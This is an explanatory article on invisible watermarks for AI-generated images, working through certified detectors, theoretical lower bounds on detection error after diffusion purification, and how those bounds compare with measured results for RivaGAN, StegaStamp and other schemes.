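Some watermarks come with a proof that no attack up to a certain size can remove them. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first ones for images. Its detector adds random Gaussian noise to the image 10,000 times, decodes each noisy copy and counts the bits that match the key. It reports a watermark if the median share of matching bits is at least 83%. A small change to the image can shift the distribution of these results only slightly, so the median cannot fall far.

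The guarantee is that no change with an ℓ2 size below a chosen radius can remove a certified mark or forge one on a certified clean image, even if the attacker knows the key and the whole detector. The method works with any decoder that reads a string of bits, and smoothed StegaStamp uses StegaStamp's decoder.

A guarantee against any attack below a given size is compatible with a theorem about every detector, because purification makes larger changes than the guarantee covers. Jiang and colleagues set the noise in their detector to a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10,000 samples and their confidence level of 99.9%, the method cannot certify a radius above about 0.32, however good the watermark is. In the Maryland experiment, purification at $t=0.2$ left a typical error of 13 steps out of 255. That would move one of Jiang and colleagues' 128 by 128 images by a distance of about 11, more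 than 30 times the largest possible radius.

Theorem 1 implies that purification must move some images by at least the certified radius. Suppose a detector has a certificate of radius $R$ for every marked image and every clean one. It can then make errors only on images that purification moves by $R$ or more. The theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the detector's error rates on marked and clean images after purification, so the shares of marked and clean images moved that far must add up to at least that minimum.

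The detector has no guarantee beyond the radius, but it may still work. For example, at the harshest setting of ordinary JPEG compression, the original detector missed 25% of marked images, while the smoothed one missed almost none. Jiang and colleagues did not test purification.

### Detectors that miss determined evaders

Tom Goldstein, a Maryland professor who helped design TreeRing, defends watermarks without disputing the theorem. "It’s OK to have a system that can only detect some things," he told WIRED in the article on the TRAILS site. He regards watermarking as harm reduction that catches low-effort fakes even if skilled attackers evade it. Yuxin Wen, TreeRing's first author, who like Goldstein has a stake in the technology, said the Maryland results disappoint only people who expected too much of watermarks. Feizi, however, doubts that watermarking is a good use of resources for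 companies like Google.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures carry a watermark, and attackers have purified 15 of those so well that the detector misses them. If the detector catches the other 285 and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about one of the 700 unmarked pictures, so a flag is almost always right. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which sets a minimum error rate for purified pictures, because most people never purify anything.

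The detector is less useful for showing that a picture is genuine. Only about 2% of the unflagged pictures in the example carry a watermark, but their makers deliberately hid their origin, so someone checking a suspicious photograph of a politician learns little from the absence of a flag. The flags are trustworthy only while forged watermarks are rare.

Such a detector is valuable if most of the harm comes from large numbers of careless fakes, because it can catch 95% of them, but it prevents very little if a few skilled forgers do most of the damage. Watermarks also reduce harm only if they stay troublesome to remove, even for unskilled people who use a removal service. Bars Juhasz, a cofounder of Undetectable, a startup that helps people evade AI detectors, told WIRED that companies like his could already remove watermarks quickly.

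Developers and lawmakers have adopted watermarks while accepting that they can sometimes fail. Jiang and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Stability AI had deployed them. Google DeepMind launched its invisible watermark, SynthID, in August 2023 and warned that it "isn’t foolproof". According to Tech Brew, Feizi's team classes systems like SynthID as low-perturbation, though the team had not tested it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to mark output in a machine-readable format. Their methods must be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, and the article sets no maximum error rate. A proof that some errors are unavoidable is therefore compatible with this requirement, but it doesn't help regulators decide how many errors to accept.

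### Watermarks combined with other tools

University of California, Berkeley professor Hany Farid told WIRED that nobody expects watermarking alone to be enough, but that robust watermarks are "part of the solution" alongside other technologies. Saberi takes this approach in DREW, which uses the watermark only to narrow the search for an image's source.

Saberi and colleagues divided each of their test collections into 1,024 groups and used 100-bit marks. On a collection of about 8,000 artworks, they cropped images to three quarters of their width and height, then enlarged them. DREW traced 99% of these to the right original, compared with 75% for a plain search by visual similarity. After purification at $t=0.2$, both methods traced 76.5%, because purification made the marks unreadable and DREW fell back on the plain search.

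The plain search works well even after purification, finding the right original among 1.2 million ImageNet pictures for 97% of the purified images. Two different photographs usually differ much more than a photograph and its marked copy, so noise that hides the mark still leaves the photograph recognisable. But the search works only for someone who has kept the original. An AI company that stored every picture it generated could use the search to recognise its own output, but not pictures from another company's model.

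## How much error the bound guarantees for real watermarks

The pessimist and the optimist both accept Theorem 1 but disagree about how much it matters for the watermarks people use. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* describes the guaranteed error as "considerable, for real-world values of Wasserstein distance". The paper gives a noise schedule and the average change each watermark makes, which is enough to check this claim. The results below come from putting those numbers into the formula and do not appear in the paper.

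### Real watermarks in the formula

RivaGAN suits the pessimist best, because its average change of 4.19 is the smallest of the watermarks in the purification experiment. The paper plots its bound for a linear schedule, in which each step of the diffusion process replaces a small share $\beta_i$ of the signal's variance with noise. This share rises from 0.0008 at the first step to 0.0120 at the last. With the usual 1,000 steps,

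$$\bar\alpha_t=\prod_{i=1}^{1000t}(1-\beta_i),\qquad \beta_i=0.0008+0.0112\,\frac{i-1}{999}.$$

At $t=0.2$, the product over 200 steps is $\bar\alpha_t\approx0.68$. If $W$ is 4.19, the marked and clean populations are $4.19\times\sqrt{0.68/0.32}\approx6.1$ noise standard deviations apart, and the bound guarantees an error sum of at least about 0.002. At $t=0.3$, with the same $W$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.475 and the guaranteed sum rises to 0.046. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other watermarks, using each one's average change as $W$.

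| Watermark | Guaranteed error sum at $t=0.2$ | At $t=0.3$ | At $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.35 |
| DwtDctSvd | 0.00005 | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| DwtDct | 0.00004 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| WatermarkDM | 0.0000001 | 0.0006 | 0.11 |
| StegaStamp | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.0001 |

At $t=0.2$, the theorem would allow a RivaGAN detector with an AUROC above 0.99999, but the real detector scored 0.623. At $t=0.3$, it would still allow 0.999. The choice of schedule makes little difference. Another common schedule, from 0.0001 to 0.02, gives RivaGAN error sums of 0.004 and 0.09 at these two values of $t$.

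The guaranteed error does become "considerable" with heavier noise. The guaranteed sum for RivaGAN is 0.35 at $t=0.5$, but the paper concedes that even $t=0.3$ may alter pictures too much for some uses. The error would also be considerable at a smaller distance, since $W=1$ guarantees a sum of 0.46 at $t=0.2$, but no watermark in the paper has an average change anywhere near that small.

Pixel scale may weaken the guarantee further. The published distances fit pixel values from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40.55 decibels for RivaGAN, which corresponds to a distance of about 4.16 on that scale in a 256 by 256 colour image. Diffusion models often use values from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance while the noise stays the same. In that case, RivaGAN's guaranteed error sum falls to about one in a billion at $t=0.2$ and 0.00007 at $t=0.3$.

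### Why the measured errors are so much larger

One possible explanation is that $W$, which nobody has measured, is well below the average change of 4.19. The experiment does imply a lower limit on $W$, because the detector still works slightly after purification, so the distributions of watermarked and unwatermarked images must still differ. An AUROC of 0.623 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.13, which at $t=0.2$ requires $W$ to be at least about 0.2. The theorem explains the whole collapse if $W$ is near 0.2 and almost none of it if $W$ is near 4.19.

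If an embedder added the same pattern to every picture, $W$ would equal the size of that pattern, because turning one population into the other would require shifting its average by that amount. If the embedder adapts its pattern to each picture, $W$ may be smaller than the average size of the changes. Averaging the changes themselves across many pictures would give a firmer lower limit, since $W$ can never be smaller than the length of the average change.

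The detectors may also contribute to the error. The theorem limits the best possible detector, but the experiment used the detectors that came with the watermarks, which were not designed for this attack. A new detector trained on purified images might find many of the watermarks they miss, and for RivaGAN at $t=0.2$ the bound allows a large improvement.

Finally, the proof covers only the damage done by the added noise, and purification can destroy more of the mark than the noise does. The denoiser also replaces fine detail with detail it generates, which may not contain what was left of the mark. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025), a study of purification as a defence against adversarial images, found that the purified images depend heavily on the random choices made inside the diffusion model.

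Zhao and colleagues compared a real detector with the theoretical limit. They attacked 500 images watermarked with DwtDctSvd, using noise 1.16 times the size of the watermark, and plotted the detector's miss rate against its false alarm rate. At that noise level, any detector's miss and false alarm rates must add up to at least 0.67. The detector did worse than the theoretical limit, as expected if the theorem is right and the detector is imperfect.

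The main experiments used much less noise, with standard deviations from 0.10 to 0.57 in the latent space of Stable Diffusion. For the theorem to guarantee as much error at these noise levels, the watermark would have to move the latent representation by less than 0.5. In pixels, a DwtDctSvd watermark of the reported quality moves a 256 by 256 image by nearly 5. The encoder would have to shrink that change about tenfold before the theorem could explain the results.

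### The smallest mark that can survive

The formula also gives a minimum size for a watermark. If an operator wants a total error of at most 0.02 on purified images, for example 1% misses and 1% false alarms, then $W$ must be at least about 3.2 at $t=0.2$.

| Noise level | Least $W$ for a total error of 0.02 | Same distance as a typical change per pixel value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| $t=0.2$ | 3.2 | 1.8 steps |
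| $t=0.3$ | 4.9 | 2.8 steps |
| $t=0.5$ | 10.5 | 6.0 steps |

The last column is for a 256 by 256 colour image with values from 0 to 1. If the diffusion model uses values from −1 to 1, half as many steps are enough. Theorem 1 rules out only marks below a certain size, which grows with the amount of noise the attacker can add. Changes of two or three steps are usually invisible, so the theorem still allows invisible marks that survive moderate purification.

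Reaching the minimum does not make a mark reliable. RivaGAN's average change is above 3.2, and its detector still failed at $t=0.2$.

A larger picture lets the designer create more distance with the same change per pixel value. A 1024 by 1024 picture has 16 times as many pixel values as a 256 by 256 one, so the distance is four times as large. An attacker can cancel this advantage by shrinking the picture first, or reduce it by adding more noise. Large pictures often tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information.

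### When false alarms must be very rare

An error sum is a poor measure for an operator who checks huge numbers of pictures. A platform that scans a billion unmarked pictures would raise 10 million false alarms at a rate of 1%, and 1,000 at a rate of one in a million. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues gives a separate limit for each false positive rate. If $\epsilon_1$ is the spoofing error and $\epsilon_2$ the evasion error, then after the attack every detector satisfies

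$$\epsilon_2\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon_1)-\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is a cap on the ℓ2 distance between any picture and its marked copy, and $L$ is a cap on how much the encoder stretches that distance. $L$ is 1 if the attacker adds the noise directly to the pixels. The standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

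The proof borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides one person's data in a published statistic. Here the noise has to hide whether a picture carries a mark. As in the proof of Theorem 1, the detector's task comes down to telling two bell curves apart, here with centres at most $\mu=L\Delta/\sigma$ standard deviations from each other, and denoising cannot help. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows that the best test sets a cut-off and flags everything beyond it. To keep false alarms at $\epsilon_1$, the cut-off must lie $\Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon_1)$ standard deviations from the clean centre. The marked curve is centred at $\mu$, so the share of it on the wrong side of the cut-off is the right-hand side of the formula. (The printed proof has $\sigma^2$ in several places where $\sigma$ belongs, but the theorem is correct.)

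For a single fixed distance, this agrees with Theorem 1. The sum of the two errors is smallest when the cut-off lies halfway between the centres, where each error is $\Phi(-\mu/2)$. Therefore

$$\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}\right)=1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2\sqrt2}\right).$$

A diffusion model scales down the image's pixel values before adding noise, which is equivalent to adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ to the original. Using this $\sigma$, setting $L=1$ and replacing $\Delta$ with $W$ gives the bound in Theorem 1.

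The two theorems differ sharply away from the halfway point. The next table takes $\mu=4$, where the guaranteed sum is only 0.046.

| False positive rate | Least share missed, from the error sum | Least share missed, from Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 18% |
| One in a million | 4.6% | 77% |

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a mark of size 4.19 has a separation of almost exactly 4 at $t=0.3$. If the watermark changed no picture by more than 4.19, a detector with one false alarm in a million would have to miss about 78% of the purified marks. At $t=0.2$ it would have to miss about 8%, forty times the guaranteed error sum of 0.2%. This strengthens the pessimistic case considerably, but the case still depends on the pixel scale. With values from −1 to 1, the share missed at $t=0.3$ falls to less than 0.1%.

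The minimum size of a mark rises too. To miss at most 1% of purified marks at $t=0.2$ with one false alarm in a million, the embedder must change some pictures by at least 4.8. Zhao and colleagues ran their detectors at a false alarm rate of about 1%, so they did not test this stricter setting.

### An average or a cap

RivaGAN's 4.19 is an average, but the formula of Zhao and colleagues needs an upper limit that holds for every picture. Theorem 1 needs only an average because changes that vary in size from picture to picture can only help the attacker when the measure is the sum of the errors.

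At a fixed low false positive rate, changing some pictures more than others can help the detector. The best detection rate as a function of distance is S-shaped: it stays near zero until the mark is large enough to clear the cut-off, then climbs steeply. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the false positive rate is one in a million. If the embedder moves every picture by 4, the detector must miss at least 77% of the marks. If the embedder instead leaves half the pictures unchanged and moves the other half by 8, the average is still 4, but a detector that recognises which pictures belong to the second half can catch nearly all of those and miss only about 50% overall. Putting the average distance into the formula would therefore give a minimum miss rate that is too high.

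Accepting the cap gives Zhao and colleagues a guarantee for each picture separately. Theorem 1 applies to the population as a whole, so the misses it requires could all fall on the pictures with the faintest marks.

For attacks in a latent space, the bound also needs a value for $L$. It is 0 if the encoder rounds pixel values and the mark sits in their last digits. Zhao and colleagues report that neural encoders substantially shrank the marks they tested. But *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* reports that another encoder, VQGAN, increased the average distance between marked and clean images from 4.19 to 8.47 for RivaGAN and from 17.4 to 118 for StegaStamp. Distances in different latent spaces are not directly comparable, but these figures show that encoding does not always bring marked and clean images closer.

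Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could exploit this by choosing a watermark that the encoder is unusually sensitive to. Such a watermark would resist attacks that use that encoder, but would be no better protected against noise added to the pixels.

### What happens to the picture

Zhao and colleagues also prove a guarantee of picture quality, which Theorem 1 lacks, provided that the denoiser already works well on clean pictures. Suppose it can take a clean picture with added noise and return something within a distance $\xi$ of the original, except with probability $\delta$. Given the marked copy instead, it returns something within the same distance of the *unmarked* original, except with probability at most

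$$\tilde\delta=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

They state $\tilde\delta$ as a minimum over a free parameter, which equals this expression. The reasoning mirrors the removal proof. If the noise hides whether a picture was marked, the denoiser cannot do much worse on marked pictures than on clean ones.

The quality guarantee is therefore strong only when the removal guarantee is strong. With $\delta=1\%$ and a separation of 1, the failure rate rises to at most 9%. With a separation of 4, the limit is 95%, which guarantees almost nothing. Stronger noise reduces the separation, but it also makes the denoiser's original task harder, so $\xi$ or $\delta$ grows. No theorem limits that growth for modern neural denoisers, so researchers have to measure it.

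In the purification experiment, image quality at $t=0.2$ was about 26 decibels, which means that the attack moved RivaGAN pictures by an ℓ2 distance of roughly 22, about five times as far as the watermark had. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* reports a similar pattern for adversarial images, where purification increased the distance to the clean original. Purification produces a similar picture with different fine detail rather than restoring the unmarked one.

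### False alarms on ordinary photographs

Theorem 1 counts false alarms only on purified clean pictures, which leaves one defence open. A detector could flag every picture that shows signs of purification, along with every picture whose watermark it can read. If it recognised those signs perfectly, it would flag all purified pictures, whether watermarked or clean. Its evasion error would then be 0 and its spoofing error, as the theorem defines it, would be 1, so the bound would hold even though the detector might hardly ever flag an untouched photograph.

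Whether this works depends on how recognisable purified pictures are. The proof doesn't limit how recognisable they can be, because it compares two sets of pictures that have both received noise, and here only one has. Better denoisers should leave fewer traces. The detector would also flag real photographs that honest users had cleaned up with a diffusion model, and anyone could discredit a genuine photograph by purifying it. A flag would show only that a diffusion model had processed the picture, which is weaker evidence than a watermark.

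### One key or many

*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* defines the watermarked population as pictures marked with one particular key. Some operators would want a separate key for each user, so that a mark identifies who made the picture. The detector must then compare each picture with every key, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

With a million keys and a total false positive rate of 1%, each key's test can have a false positive rate of only about one in 100 million. At a separation of 4, by the formula of Zhao and colleagues, the detector must then miss about 95% of purified marks, compared with 4.7% for a single key at the same total rate. A company that only wants to know whether a picture came from its own generator can avoid this increase by using one key for all its pictures, but anyone who steals that key can forge the company's mark on any picture.
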